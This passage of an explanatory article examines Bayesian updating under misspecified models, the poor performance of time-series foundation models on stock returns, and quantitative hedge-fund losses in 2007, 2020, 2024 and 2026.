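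This prior can be badly wrong for stocks. In a collection where the average change differs between series by as much as the noise within each series, the right weight on the observed average after 21 observations is 21/22, or 95%. For daily stock returns with a volatility of 1% and a prior standard deviation of 5 percentage points a year for the average, the right weight after the same number of observations is only 0.8%. A model that applied the collection's prior to unpredictable stock returns would have an out-of-sample R² of about −14% with five days of data, −4% with 21 and −0.4% with 252. Its forecasts would improve with longer histories but remain less accurate than a forecast of zero.

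### Generic models on stock returns

*Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, first published in November 2025 and revised a year later) reports the largest test of these models on stock returns. The models forecast each US stock's next-day excess return from 2001 to 2023, using only that stock's past returns.

Measured against a forecast of zero, the largest version of Chronos, used without further training, had an out-of-sample R² of −47% with five days of returns, −24% with 21, −2.5% with 252 and −1.4% with 512. These results are worse than those in the simple example above but follow the same pattern. CatBoost, a standard program for boosted trees, scored between −0.25% and −0.03%. The public models may have seen some of the test period during their original training, in which case even these poor results could overstate their accuracy.

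Rahimikia and colleagues then fine-tuned Chronos by continuing its training on US stock returns. With 512 days of returns, R² fell slightly to −1.9%, and portfolios based on the forecasts earned almost nothing.

Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin attribute such failures to having too little local data to move a model far from its prior without overfitting. That could explain failures in a model fine-tuned on one stock, but Rahimikia and colleagues used a panel of US stocks that grew to 131 million daily returns, enough to outweigh almost any reasonable prior. A more likely reason is that fine-tuning stops after limited training and is not a full Bayesian update. The study used the developers' recommended settings, which may not suit such noisy data.

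Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin ran a much smaller test in June 2026. They compared six pretrained models, without fine-tuning, with five neural networks trained separately on each stock's returns from 2014 to 2024. Each model was given 512 days of returns and forecast the next 20 trading days for Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta. The test covered ten such periods between August 2024 and February 2026.

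The pretrained models had the smallest average absolute error in eight of ten comparisons. These amount to only five comparisons, because each stock appears twice, once with ordinary returns and once with logarithmic returns. For Apple, JPMorgan and Meta, even the best model did worse than a forecast of zero return.

The gains for the other two stocks were suspiciously large. The best model reduced the average absolute error by 9% for Amazon and 23% for Google. If returns were normally distributed, a 23% reduction would correspond to an R² of about 40%, but Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin themselves note that values in this field are typically below 1%. The significance tests for the two stocks also gave the same p-value, 0.0421, for different models. An error in the evaluation seems more likely than returns this predictable. It is safer to conclude that a generic model may be a better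 choice than a neural network trained on a single stock, but that both often do worse than a forecast of zero return.

### Models trained on financial data

Rahimikia and colleagues also trained smaller versions of the same models from scratch on financial data alone, which replaces the generic prior with one learned from past stock returns. They repeated the training for every test year, using data only up to the end of the previous year, so the training data included no future returns.

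The comparison uses a strategy that, each day, buys the tenth of stocks with a model's highest forecasts and bets against the tenth with its lowest. The table gives results before trading costs for models that take 512 days of past returns as input.

| Model | Yearly return | Yearly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos, generic | 20% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, trained on US stock returns | 37% | 5.42 |
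| CatBoost | 47% | 6.39 |

The model trained on financial data achieved nearly twice the Sharpe ratio of a generic model with about 15 times as many parameters. The financial model still did not beat boosted trees, which take far less compute to train.

More data improved some models further. Rahimikia and colleagues trained a small version of TimesFM on returns from 94 countries and regions, together with monthly company characteristics treated as extra series. Its Sharpe ratio rose by 4.00, to 7.62, which was higher than CatBoost's. But replacing the company characteristics with artificial series from Gaussian processes brought comparable gains. Those series contain no information about companies, so the benefit may come more from regularization than from information about markets.

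An investor could not have achieved anything close to these Sharpe ratios. CatBoost's return of 47% a year is about 0.19% a day, and the portfolio needs new positions every day. At a trading cost of 0.20%, only some of the models Rahimikia and colleagues tested still had positive Sharpe ratios. At 0.40%, every model in their cost comparison lost money.

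## Updating when the true market lies outside the model

Every forecasting model covers only certain kinds of market. In some models the average return can drift, in others it can jump, and a pretrained network covers whatever its training series contained. Bayes' rule shifts probability among the possibilities a model covers. When the model is misspecified, none of its parameter settings matches the true process, so updating can only shift probability among wrong descriptions of the market.

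### Where the posterior settles

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens to the posterior in the long run. Under certain conditions, it settles on the description closest to the truth among those the model allows, however poor that description is. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

distance of θ = average of [log P_true(r) − log P(r | θ)]

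The average is over the returns that the market really produces.

In the earlier example with a true daily volatility of 2%, the distance is 0.81 for the calm description (1%) and 0.04 for the turbulent one (2.5%). An average day adds the difference, about 0.76, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of turbulence, so the odds roughly double every day. Within a month the forecaster is practically certain that volatility is 2.5%, which is a quarter too high.

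Two descriptions can also be equally close to the true market, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles. In the two-volatility case, the descriptions are equally close when the true volatility is about 1.48%. After a year, a forecaster who started with even odds then has more than an 80% chance of being at least 99% sure of one description. Luck alone determines which one, and the forecaster may later become just as sure of the other.

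Averaging over models does not prevent this. Suppose each day's volatility is 1% or 2.5% with equal probability, and the forecaster averages two models that each assume one of these values is constant. Equal weights would give exactly the right forecast, but updating would shift the weights until the forecaster became certain of 2.5%. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) discusses the advantages of predicting with a combination of models known to be wrong. It also extends Berk's result to data that depend on their own past, as stock returns do when volatile days cluster. For such data, convergence requires conditions on how the prior fits the unknown true process, so a forecaster apparently cannot guarantee it by choosing a careful prior.

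### More data, more false confidence

Suppose a stock index with a volatility of 16% a year has an average excess return of 8% for 32 years and 3% for the next 32. A forecaster assumes a constant average and starts with a flat prior. The closest constant to this history is 5.5%, and the posterior settles near it with a standard error of 2 points. The estimate is about 2.5 points too low for the first half and 2.5 points too high for the second. It would fall to 4% only after the new average of 3% had lasted 128 years.

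After 64 years, the 95% interval typically runs from 1.6% to 9.4%. It is wide enough to include both true averages, so the false confidence is still moderate. It gets worse with more data, as long as the break comes halfway through:

| Years of data | Typical estimate | Stated standard error | Chance that the 95% interval contains the current average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.5% | 4 points | 90% |
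| 64 | 5.5% | 2 points | 76% |
| 256 | 5.5% | 1 point | 29% |

Berk's theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it assumes all returns come from the same distribution. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives a preliminary extension to independent data whose distribution changes.

A forecaster's stated uncertainty can be wrong even when the estimate is right. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, consider a forecaster who estimates an average while assuming the wrong volatility. The posterior still centres on the true average, but its width depends on the assumed volatility rather than the true one. If the forecaster assumes 1% a day and the truth is 1.5%, a 95% interval contains the true average only 81% of the time. If the truth is 0.7%, the interval contains it more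 than 99% of the time and is wider than necessary.

### Measuring how wrong investors are

If investors themselves use a model without breaks, their mistakes should affect prices. In *Mislearning of Factor Risk Premia under Structural Breaks*, Yimeng Qiu (March 2026) models investors who use a Kalman filter that allows only for slow drift in a factor's average return. The average also sometimes jumps, and after a jump the investors' forecasts stay wrong for many months.

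Qiu measures the problem by comparing two predictive densities for each month's return:

Δ = log(density with breaks / density without breaks)

A high Δ means that the model without breaks found the return much more surprising. In the theoretical version, the month has a probability p of a break, and

Δ = log[(1 − p) + p × L]

where L is the density of the return if there is a break, divided by its density if there is none. Suppose that p is 2%, and that a break leaves the expected return unchanged but raises the standard deviation of the month's return from 4% to 8%. A return 16 points below the forecast then gives a Δ of 1.6, because allowing for a break makes it about five times as probable. A return exactly equal to the forecast gives −0.01.

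The main tests use monthly returns on six standard factors: the market, size, value, profitability, investment and momentum. The data run from July 1963 to January 2026, except for momentum, which starts in 1927. Qiu then asked whether a high Δ predicts returns and risk over the next 3, 6 and 12 months.

At 3 and 6 months, Δ did not significantly predict returns or Sharpe ratios. At 12 months, a Δ one unit higher preceded a return 1.45 percentage points higher, along with a higher Sharpe ratio. Both results were significant (p-values of 0.003 and 0.006), but only after Qiu controlled for volatility and market uncertainty, which cut the sample almost in half. In the full sample without these controls, the return was only 0.4 points higher and neither result was significant. An alternative set of five factors gave weaker results in the same direction.

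The pattern was different for long-short portfolios based on 212 anomalies. A high Δ did not predict their Sharpe ratios, but it preceded larger drawdowns (losses from a previous peak) and more downside volatility. These effects were statistically strong but small. A one-unit rise in Δ preceded about 0.3 percentage points of extra drawdown. By type of anomaly, a high Δ preceded better Sharpe ratios for those based on profitability and worse ones for those based on investment.

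Qiu attributes the higher returns on the standard factors to a premium that investors demand for uncertainty about the model. For the anomalies, Qiu proposes that mistakes are harder to trade against and so lead to instability instead. Qiu also tested the decade from 2016, when index funds' share of fund assets rose from 28% to 53%. The link between a high Δ and higher later returns was weaker when the lagged share was larger, perhaps because fewer investors were trading on their beliefs. But the share rose through most of the decade, and after Qiu removed its trend, the effect was no longer significant.

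### Does the measure capture investors' mistakes?

The study contains no data on what investors believed. Qiu assumes they used the model without breaks. A high Δ therefore shows only that one statistical model outperformed another that month, and investors may have used neither.

The fitted models also differ from the theory, in which mistakes last because investors expect average returns to change very little. In the fitted model without breaks, only 6% of any change in the market's expected return remains after a month, and at most 49% remains for any of the six factors. An investor who used it would correct at least half of any error within a month, so the model cannot represent investors who take years to notice a break.

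The fitted "break" model is really a model of changing volatility. It switches between two recurring states, with monthly market volatility of 2.8% in one and 5.6% in the other. The market spent 47% of all months in the high-volatility state, which is far too often for a rare break. Its average Δ in those months was slightly negative, at −0.02, whereas the two models' overall fit implies an average of about +0.08 across all months. A high Δ was therefore more typical of calm months for the market. A high Δ also preceded significantly lower volatility, which on its own would raise the Sharpe ratio over the following year.

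The study also relies on hindsight. Qiu describes Δ as observable when an investor forms a portfolio, but reports a single set of parameters for each factor, fitted to the whole period. The value of Δ for 1995 therefore depends partly on returns from 2008 and 2020. This makes the study weak evidence about how investors learn, although it is still good evidence that constant-volatility models fit factor returns badly.

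### When investors are learning too

Prices depend on investors' forecasts, and investors revise those forecasts as data arrive. But forecasters usually assume that the process generating returns is unaffected by people studying it. Allan Timmermann showed in 1993 that investors' learning might make returns look predictable and prices look too volatile.

Lewellen and Shanken (2002), in *Learning, Asset-Pricing Tests, and Market Efficiency*, extended the argument to fully rational Bayesian investors. In their simplest model, a stock's yearly dividends vary randomly around an average that never changes. Investors do not know this average, start with a flat prior and do not mind risk. After t years, the price is

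price = average dividend so far / interest rate

Suppose that the interest rate is 5% and the true average dividend is 0.05, so the stock is worth 1. After 25 years, dividends happen to have averaged 0.06, and the price is 1.20, which investors expect to stay the same. A researcher who knew the true average would expect the price to fall by about 0.008 in the next year and to keep falling after that. Researchers who look back over many such episodes will find that high prices came before low returns. Investors may know about this pattern too, but they cannot profit from it, because they never know whether the current price is too high or too low.

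Learning also changes volatility. Each new dividend moves the estimated average less than the one before, so the standard deviation of the yearly return is

σ × [1 + 1 / (interest rate × (t + 1))]

where σ is the standard deviation of dividends. With a σ of 0.10, it falls from 0.28 after ten years to 0.14 after 50. Nothing about the dividends has changed, yet a forecaster who assumes stationary returns is using the wrong model.

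In a more realistic version, the growth rate of dividends changes at fixed intervals, and investors must start learning again. Volatility jumps at each change and then declines, although dividends are no more volatile than before. Lewellen and Shanken simulated about 75 years of yearly data with two such regimes and regressed returns on the dividend yield. The table gives the slopes, corrected for the error that Stambaugh described. The first two columns give the standard deviation of growth rates across regimes.

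| True value | What investors believe | Average slope on the dividend yield |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.74 |
| 2.5% | 1.4% | −0.37 |
| 1.4% | 2.5% | 1.28 |

A positive slope means that prices tend to reverse, and a negative slope means that they tend to continue in the same direction. Investors who expect too little change react too slowly, which creates momentum. But even investors with exactly the right beliefs produce a positive slope. The effect is hard to detect in a single history, since the average t-statistics in these three cases were only 0.5 to 1.3. It is still a reason to doubt that every historical link between the dividend yield and returns was an opportunity investors missed.

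### Patterns that nobody could have traded

Learning matters more when investors have many things to learn at once. *Market efficiency in the age of big data* (Martin and Nagel, 2022) models companies whose cash flows depend on many characteristics, with coefficients that investors have to estimate. The investors start with the best possible prior, the distribution from which the true coefficients were drawn. They shrink their estimates by exactly the right amount and set prices equal to expected cash flows.

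Returns are then the investors' forecast errors. If they overestimated the value of a characteristic, every company with a lot of it will have disappointing returns. A researcher who later regresses returns on the characteristics will pick up these errors.

A simplified calculation shows why the number of characteristics matters. Suppose investors' prior and past data are together worth four periods of observations, so their remaining uncertainty about each coefficient has a quarter of the variance of the noise in a single period's estimate. A researcher then tests whether the characteristics predicted returns in the next period, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The test finds predictability 11% of the time with five characteristics and 97% of the time with 500, because investors' many small errors about the coefficients add up. The characteristics really did predict returns in that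 period, so these are not false alarms, but an investor could not have known beforehand which of them would have positive coefficients.

In this model, a portfolio based on the researcher's regression earns nothing on average in the following period. Martin and Nagel therefore argue that, when there are many predictors, out-of-sample tests measure something different from in-sample tests, and that an in-sample pattern alone is weak evidence that investors were irrational or wanted a reward for risk.

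Lewellen and Shanken found that even an out-of-sample test can mislead. In their model, an investor who buys the stock only when average dividends are below some fixed cutoff earns a profit on average over repeated histories with the same true average dividend. Bayesian investors still expect no profit because, as far as they know, the true average could be above or below their estimate. The two papers differ mainly in that Martin and Nagel average over true coefficients drawn from the investors' prior, while Lewellen and Shanken hold the true value fixed.

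Martin and Nagel also tested US stocks, using each stock's monthly returns and squared returns over the previous 120 months as predictors. They ran a ridge regression on five decades of data and found the well-known patterns, including momentum and long-term reversals. When they estimated the regression on 20-year windows and used it to predict later returns, predictability was generally much weaker, and almost zero in recent years.

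The forecasts worked to some extent in the early decades, which the model with optimal learning cannot explain. Martin and Nagel suggest that investors at the time were less able to process price histories than later investors, and shrank their estimates too much or ignored useful predictors. Investors may also have eliminated the patterns by trading on them once they knew about them, and the test does not distinguish between these explanations.

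### Tempering the likelihood

If the model is wrong, a forecaster can give the data less influence. A tempered likelihood does this with a power η between zero and one:

P(θ | r) ∝ P(r | θ)^η × P(θ)

Raising the likelihood to the power of one half makes 64 years of returns count as 32. In the example where the average return falls from 8% to 3%, the estimate stays at 5.5%, but its stated standard error rises from 2 to 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval then contains the current average of 3% 94% of the time, up from 76%.

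If the average had never changed, these intervals would be 41% wider than necessary. Tempering also slows the response to real changes. With an exponent of one half, detecting a doubling of daily volatility would take about 20 trading days instead of ten.

The right power depends on how the model is wrong, which the forecaster usually does not know. With 256 years of data and the same drop halfway through, a 95% interval would have the right coverage only if the power were about 0.22. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) compares methods for choosing the power. A single power also reduces the weight of old and new returns equally, so it cannot move the estimate towards the current average. Discounting old returns more heavily can do that.

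### Heavier tails

A Student-t distribution protects against a different error, which is treating an extreme return as almost impossible. Suppose returns are in fact normal, and a forecaster uses a Student-t with five degrees of freedom and the best-fitting scale. The forecaster then gives each day's return about 2% less probability density, on average, than the normal distribution would. But on a day with a five-standard-deviation move, the Student-t density is about 625 times the normal density. In total log-likelihood, the gain from one such day offsets the loss from about 350 ordinary days.

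Heavier tails therefore do little harm in calm times, but they delay recognition of a turbulent market, as in the earlier fall from 48% to 29%. They barely help when the average return changes. A drop of 5 points a year is only 0.02% a day, too small to see in any single return, and the estimate after 64 years would still be close to 5.5%.

### Always allowing for a new regime

Change-point models always assign some probability, p, to a new regime being about to begin. By Qiu's formula, this reduces the logarithm of a month's predictive density by at most −log(1 − p). If one break is expected per decade, the density falls by less than 1% a month.

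The cost to the estimated average is much larger. Suppose that the forecaster expects a break once a decade, with a typical size of 5 points. A Kalman filter that allows for the same amount of change has a yearly gain of about 0.09. The table compares its typical error with that of the constant-average model, in percentage points a year:

| Situation | Constant average | Filter that allows for change |
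|---|---|---|
| 64 years without a break | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 10 years after the fall from 8% to 3% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 32 years after the fall | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The filter is only slightly more accurate than the wrong model ten years after the fall, and it is less accurate by the end of the 64 years. Allowing for breaks makes the forecaster rely more on recent returns, which contain too little information about the average.

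The same allowance is much more useful for volatility. With the earlier 2% floor on the prior probability of turbulence, one move of three standard deviations raises that probability to about 26%. An investor who holds stocks in inverse proportion to the forecast variance then sells more than half of them, and usually buys them back within a few days. In a calm market with normally distributed returns, this happens about once every year and a half. But after a long calm period, the forecaster needs only about three ordinary turbulent days, instead of 74, to consider turbulence as likely as calm.

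## Trading losses when markets changed, 2007 to 2026

Selling after a jump in volatility makes sense for an investor whose trades don't move prices, but large funds push prices down when they sell. Some of their worst losses came when many of them sold similar stocks at once. The best-known cases involve quantitative hedge funds, private investment funds that trade on the forecasts of statistical models.

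Such cases can show that forecasts trained on past data failed when the market changed, but not that Bayes' rule failed, because funds rarely disclose their models. Outsiders don't know whether a fund used a prior, how often it updated or what it forecast. The dividend yield's failure as a predictor in the 1990s is easier to study because researchers had published the equations.

A loss does not always mean that a forecast was wrong. A fund that holds four times its capital in stocks loses 20% of that capital when they fall 5%, and its lenders may force it to sell before prices recover. Explanations of trading losses are also biased, because most come from funds' letters to clients they want to keep, and newspapers write more about the biggest losers than about similar funds that had an ordinary year.

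### August 2007

By the summer of 2007, losses on risky US mortgages had spread through the credit markets, but the stock market was still fairly calm. The S&P 500 rose on August 7 and 8, yet on those two days many quantitative funds lost more than their managers had thought possible. Most were market-neutral, balancing the stocks they bought with short positions in others, so a fall in the whole market should hardly have affected them. Newspapers reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30% at some of the most consistently profitable funds.

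David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Even one such move is practically impossible under a normal distribution, so his remark is better evidence of overconfidence in a risk model than of bad luck. Khandani and Lo concluded in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) that either returns have extremely fat tails or volatility sometimes jumps.

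Khandani and Lo had no data on the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple market-neutral strategy on daily US stock returns. Each day it buys the previous day's losers and bets against the winners:

position in stock i = −(Rᵢ − Rₘ) / N

Here Rᵢ is the stock's return on the previous day, Rₘ is the average return of all N stocks, and the positions add up to zero. The table shows the strategy's returns at two levels of leverage. Leverage is the combined size of the long and short positions divided by the fund's capital.

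| | Leverage of 2 | Leverage of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday, August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Whole week | −0.43% | −1.72% |

The higher leverage is realistic, because a fund would have needed leverage of almost 9 in 2007 to earn as much as in 1998. As more money went into such strategies, the average daily return of this one before trading costs fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007.

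Khandani and Lo attribute the losses to forced selling. A large fund or bank trading desk, perhaps one with losses on mortgages, needed cash quickly and closed its stock positions because they were the easiest to sell. This lowered the prices of stocks it had bought and raised the prices of those it had bet against. Other funds with similar positions lost money and cut their own holdings, which caused further losses. Prices rebounded when the selling stopped, which would have been unlikely if the strategy's forecasts had permanently stopped working.

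The same strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia's default forced many bond funds to sell. By 2007, far more money was in similar strategies, and the funds were probably using more leverage. This supports the idea that crowding, where many investors hold the same positions, explains why the two years differed.

In a 2008 follow-up with the same main title, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo used records of individual trades. They found signs that funds had begun closing positions in July, with a short burst on August 1 and a longer one on the morning of August 6. From August 8, traders who normally profit by absorbing other people's sales also seem to have withdrawn. Khandani and Lo stress that all this evidence is indirect. In 2007 they had written that some people in the industry knew what had happened, but by 2008 they doubted that even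 those involved fully knew.

Goldman Sachs's asset-management arm gave a similar account and argued that nobody could have forecast how much other funds would sell. That is a reasonable defence of its forecasts of average returns, but a weaker one of its risk model, because a fund can allow for the possibility that others will sell without knowing when.

Updating the volatility estimate could make the losses worse. Suppose a fund ran the simulated strategy at a leverage of 2 and adjusted its positions every evening to keep its risk constant. Its volatility estimate started at the strategy's 2006 level of 0.52% a day and gave older returns less weight, using the discount factor of 0.925 from Woitschig and West's basic model. By Thursday evening, the estimate would have reached 1.2% and the fund would have cut its positions by 57%. Its daily returns would have added up to a loss of 5.2% by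 then, compared with 6.9% for a fund that kept its positions unchanged. But it would have missed over half of Friday's rebound, so its loss over the four days would have been 2.7% instead of 0.9%.

The higher volatility forecast was right, since Friday's move was the largest of all. The model's error was that it did not allow for prices to recover after forced selling. In Pastor and Stambaugh's model, bad returns can raise the forecast of future returns, and an investor who similarly allowed for a recovery might have kept their positions.

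### Renaissance in 2020

In March 2020, the pandemic caused the fastest fall into a bear market on record. The S&P 500 lost almost 20% in the first quarter, including dividends, and then gained 47% by the end of the year. Renaissance Technologies, the world's largest quantitative hedge-fund firm, had three funds open to outside investors. They lost 19%, 31% and 32% that year, according to Bloomberg's *Renaissance Clients Pull Out After Firm’s Rotten Run of Results*.

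The largest fund, Institutional Equities, lost 14% in the first quarter, less than the market lost. Its full-year result implies that it lost about another 6% between April and December, while the market was recovering. Most of its underperformance therefore came after the crash.

Renaissance's explanation to clients fits this pattern. A portfolio's beta is the percentage by which it tends to move when the market moves 1%, and Renaissance used estimates of beta to decide how much market exposure to take. In an April letter, it wrote that its systems had added exposure in early January and reversed this later in the quarter. In September, it wrote that the funds had been under-hedged in the March collapse and over-hedged in the rebound, because the models had "overcompensated" for the original trouble.

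An example shows how late updating can cause both errors. Suppose a fund's stocks have a beta of 1 in normal times and 1.3 in a crash. To avoid market exposure, the fund shorts the index in proportion to a beta estimated from the last 60 trading days. The market starts with a daily volatility of 1%. It then falls 30% over 20 days with a daily volatility of 4%, and rises 30% over the next 40 days with a daily volatility of 2%.

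A regression weights each day by the square of the market's move, so a typical crash day counts 16 times as much as a calm one. Five days into the crash, the estimated beta is about 1.18. The crash days stay in the window long after the crash ends, so forty days into the rebound the estimate is still 1.2, although the true beta has been 1 the whole time.

The fund loses about 3 percentage points in the fall because its hedge is too small, and about 7 in the rebound because its hedge is too large. With a ten-day window, it would lose only about 1 point in the fall and 2 in the rebound, but its estimates would be much noisier in ordinary months. Renaissance's models may work quite differently. The example only shows that a standard estimate can react quickly to a crash and still stay distorted by it for too long.

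Renaissance's Medallion fund, which is open only to current and former partners, gained 76% in the same year, one of its investors told Institutional Investor. The investor said the Institutional Equities fund holds stocks for six months to a year, while Medallion holds them for much less time and so adapts faster. Medallion had huge swings in March but adjusted to the rebound. The investor added that the two funds run on the same software and have the same senior managers.

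This is an imperfect test of fast against slow updating because Medallion also uses more leverage, needs forecasts of different things for its short holding periods, and limits its size so that its trades don't push prices too much. But the same contrast appeared in another crisis year, 2008, when Medallion gained 82% and the Institutional Equities fund lost 16%.

By December, Renaissance was also attributing its losses to bad luck. Its letter to clients called recent performance terrible but said that, under the firm's own model, some results this bad were to be expected over such a long track record. One year's return can't establish whether that explanation is right. Suppose a client is 90% sure that a fund earns 10% a year on average, and otherwise believes it earns nothing. The fund then loses 19%. If its volatility is 10% a year, Bayes' rule cuts the client's 90% to 45%. If its volatility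 is 20%, the probability falls only to 83%. The result depends on a volatility estimate that the same year's returns have made doubtful. Many clients did not wait for more evidence, and the firm's public funds faced at least $5 billion in withdrawals from December to February.

Crowding explains the 2020 losses less well than those of 2007. Bloomberg's *Renaissance, Two Sigma See Losses as Quant Giants Navigate Chaos* (2020) reported that 480 computer-driven funds lost only about 1% on average in the first ten months of 2020. The main fund of D.E. Shaw, another large quantitative firm, gained about 15%. At Two Sigma, one fund lost 23% and another gained 5%. These differences suggest that the losses depended mostly on each fund's models. The Institutional Equities fund also did not recover quickly, losing another 9.5% in January 2021.

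### Chinese quantitative funds in February 2024

In 2023, shares of large Chinese companies fell while those of small ones rose. Many quantitative funds in China promise to beat a particular stock index, and some had quietly added small stocks from outside it to improve their returns. According to a Bloomberg article in Fortune, *‘Markets are brutal’* (2024), this raised returns until small stocks slumped in early 2024.

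Some clients then withdrew their money, and the funds sold small stocks to pay them. The falling prices also triggered losses on derivatives known as snowballs, which led brokers to sell stock-index futures. The futures became cheaper relative to the stocks, so hedging with them cost market-neutral funds more. Some of these funds were highly leveraged, and they sold stocks too.

Government-led funds then bought exchange-traded funds that track the main indexes, while regulators restricted the lending of shares to short sellers and limited sales by some leveraged products. In the two weeks to February 8, the leading quantitative funds lagged the CSI 500, an index of medium-sized companies, by an average of 12 percentage points.

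Mingxi Capital, a fund manager in Shanghai, blamed the interventions and wrote that its models had "switched from doing it right to getting it wrong repeatedly". A model trained on past prices had little basis for predicting how stocks would respond to purchases and trading limits that had few precedents. Updating quickly might not have helped, because the rules were changing within days.

Zhejiang High-Flyer, another manager, gave a more mechanical reason. Its products often held more than 2,000 stocks. In the week to February 8, the CSI 500 rose almost 13%, but only 11% of mainland stocks did better than that. A fund holding so many stocks was almost certain to lag the index, even if it ranked them as well as usual. The fund had still taken the risk of holding stocks outside its index.

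Li Minghong, who selects hedge funds for clients at Beijing Yikun Asset Management, blamed a rush out of crowded quantitative strategies. Small stocks were already falling when the state intervened, which supports this view. The interventions probably made a bad start to the year the worst on record.

The managers also disagreed about what to learn from it. Qilin and Lingjun told investors they had upgraded their models over the week-long holiday that followed. Yanfu left its models alone, expecting their advantage to return, and called the chance of a repeat "very small". Each choice amounts to a prior about whether the market had changed permanently, and two weeks of returns were too little data to tell which was right.

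### The losses of 2026

Goldman Sachs lends to many hedge funds and tracks their daily results. It divides stock funds into three groups: stock pickers who study companies, systematic funds that follow models, and multi-strategy firms that spread their money over many teams. From the pandemic to the end of 2025, the three groups never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day. In 2026, all three lost more than that on February 4, July 28 and October 15, as the trade site HedgeCo.Net reported in *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), relaying Reuters.

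The October losses began when unexpectedly high US inflation revived fears of higher interest rates. Shares of companies that supply chips, power and data centres for AI fell sharply. Hedge funds had been adding to these stocks since early 2025, but between October 8 and 14 they sold more than they bought five days in a row. Most of the selling came from funds closing positions rather than making new bets against the stocks.

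Hedge funds did worse on October 22, when stock pickers lost 1.4%, systematic funds 1.3% and multi-strategy firms 1.9%, according to Goldman figures reported in 金融界's *对冲基金三大股票策略首次同日跌超1% 多策略平台下跌1.9%* (2026). Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst daily losses since Covid as tech rout deepens* linked the fall to doubts about whether spending on AI infrastructure could last, and reported that funds were reducing leverage and closing crowded positions.

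Bruno Schneller of Erlen Capital Management said the October sell-off had exposed how many funds were trading the same theme through portfolios that looked different. This is a better explanation than a failure of statistical models alone, because stock pickers lost money too. A fall in the whole market is not enough to explain the losses either, because there was no day during the tariff sell-off of April 2025 when all three groups lost more than 0.8%. Still, Goldman may have picked that threshold after seeing the losses, and its data do not show which stocks each fund held.

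The fall was much larger in China. The CSI 300, an index of the largest companies, lost 8.5% in October, its worst month since early 2016, according to EconoTimes' *China’s CSI 300 Posts Record 12-Week Losing Streak in October* (2026). The table shows the results of quantitative strategies reported in Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

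| Type of strategy | October 2026 | Year to the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to the CSI 1000 (smaller companies) | −16.7% | −13% |
| Linked to the CSI 300 | −11% | −8.5% |
| Market-neutral | −3% to −5% | not given |

Most of these losses came from the fall in the market. Strategies linked to the CSI 300 did about 2.5 percentage points worse than their index, so over three quarters of their loss came from the exposure to Chinese stocks that their clients had chosen. Bad forecasts may explain the long-only strategies' shortfall against their indexes, which was at most 4.4 points for any of the six types, and the market-neutral funds' losses. Strategies linked to the CSI 2000, an index of even smaller companies, were still 18.5 points ahead of it for the year.

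Hedgeweek's *Chinese hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October AI selloff* reported that some Chinese funds whose managers choose stocks themselves, without relying on models, also lost more than 10%. It is therefore hard to blame quantitative methods for the whole episode, although both kinds of manager may have expected the same technology stocks to keep rising.

By late November, the market was volatile enough that automatic updating led some funds to sell stocks. Volatility-control funds hold fewer stocks when their estimate of volatility rises. A fund that targets annual volatility of 10% holds 63% of its money in stocks if daily volatility is 1%, but only 21% if it is 3%. According to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*, which also relays a Bloomberg report, such funds had sold about $400 billion of stocks since mid-October.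 The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, was moving by 3% to 6% on some days.

Stocks had recently recovered, but funds that follow price trends were still betting against the main US indexes because their models had not yet detected a lasting improvement. Goldman's traders expected the funds to sell another $68 billion of stocks worldwide within five trading days.

### Crowded positions or failed forecasts?

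Khandani and Lo describe a thought experiment that separates the two explanations. Suppose many funds buy every stock with an odd identification number and bet against every stock with an even one. The numbers have no predictive value, yet if one large fund closes its positions quickly, all the others lose money, as the quantitative funds did in 2007. Crowding can therefore cause losses even when no forecast has become less accurate.

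Price movements after the loss also help distinguish the two explanations. Forced selling pushes prices away from their usual relationships, so they should recover once it stops. If the old relationships have changed, there is no reason to expect a recovery. The simulated strategy's rebound on August 10, 2007 equaled 86% of its losses over the previous three days, which is strong evidence for forced selling. In China in 2024, Yanfu reported that some products had already recovered a significant part of their losses relative to their index by February 8, but this is weaker evidence than the simulation because the firm was trying to keep its clients. Renaissance's outside funds had no comparable rebound in 2020, and the firm described an error in its models.

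Crowded trades often begin with similar forecasts. Funds train their models on the same price histories, buy risk software from the same few suppliers and look for the same patterns. Bayesian updating makes their forecasts still more alike, because funds that start with different priors move closer together as they see the same data. If two funds each give the data a weight of 57%, as happened under the looser of Wachter and Warusawitharana's sceptical priors, 43% of their initial disagreement remains. Updating may therefore improve each fund's forecast but make its position more dangerous, unless the fund also allows for the risk that others will sell.

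The risk of a mass sale is hard to estimate from prices. The simulated strategy's returns before August 2007 contained no example of one, and steady profits had encouraged funds to borrow more. A prior could have helped if it had assigned some probability to a mass sale, based, for example, on the known growth of similar funds. Khandani and Lo recommend adding measures of liquidity and common holdings to risk models for much the same reason.

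It is too early to know whether prices will return to their old relationships after October 2026. On November 26, Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity exposure for fifth week as inflows hit $150bn* reported that hedge funds were still cutting their exposure to stocks while longer-term investors were buying.
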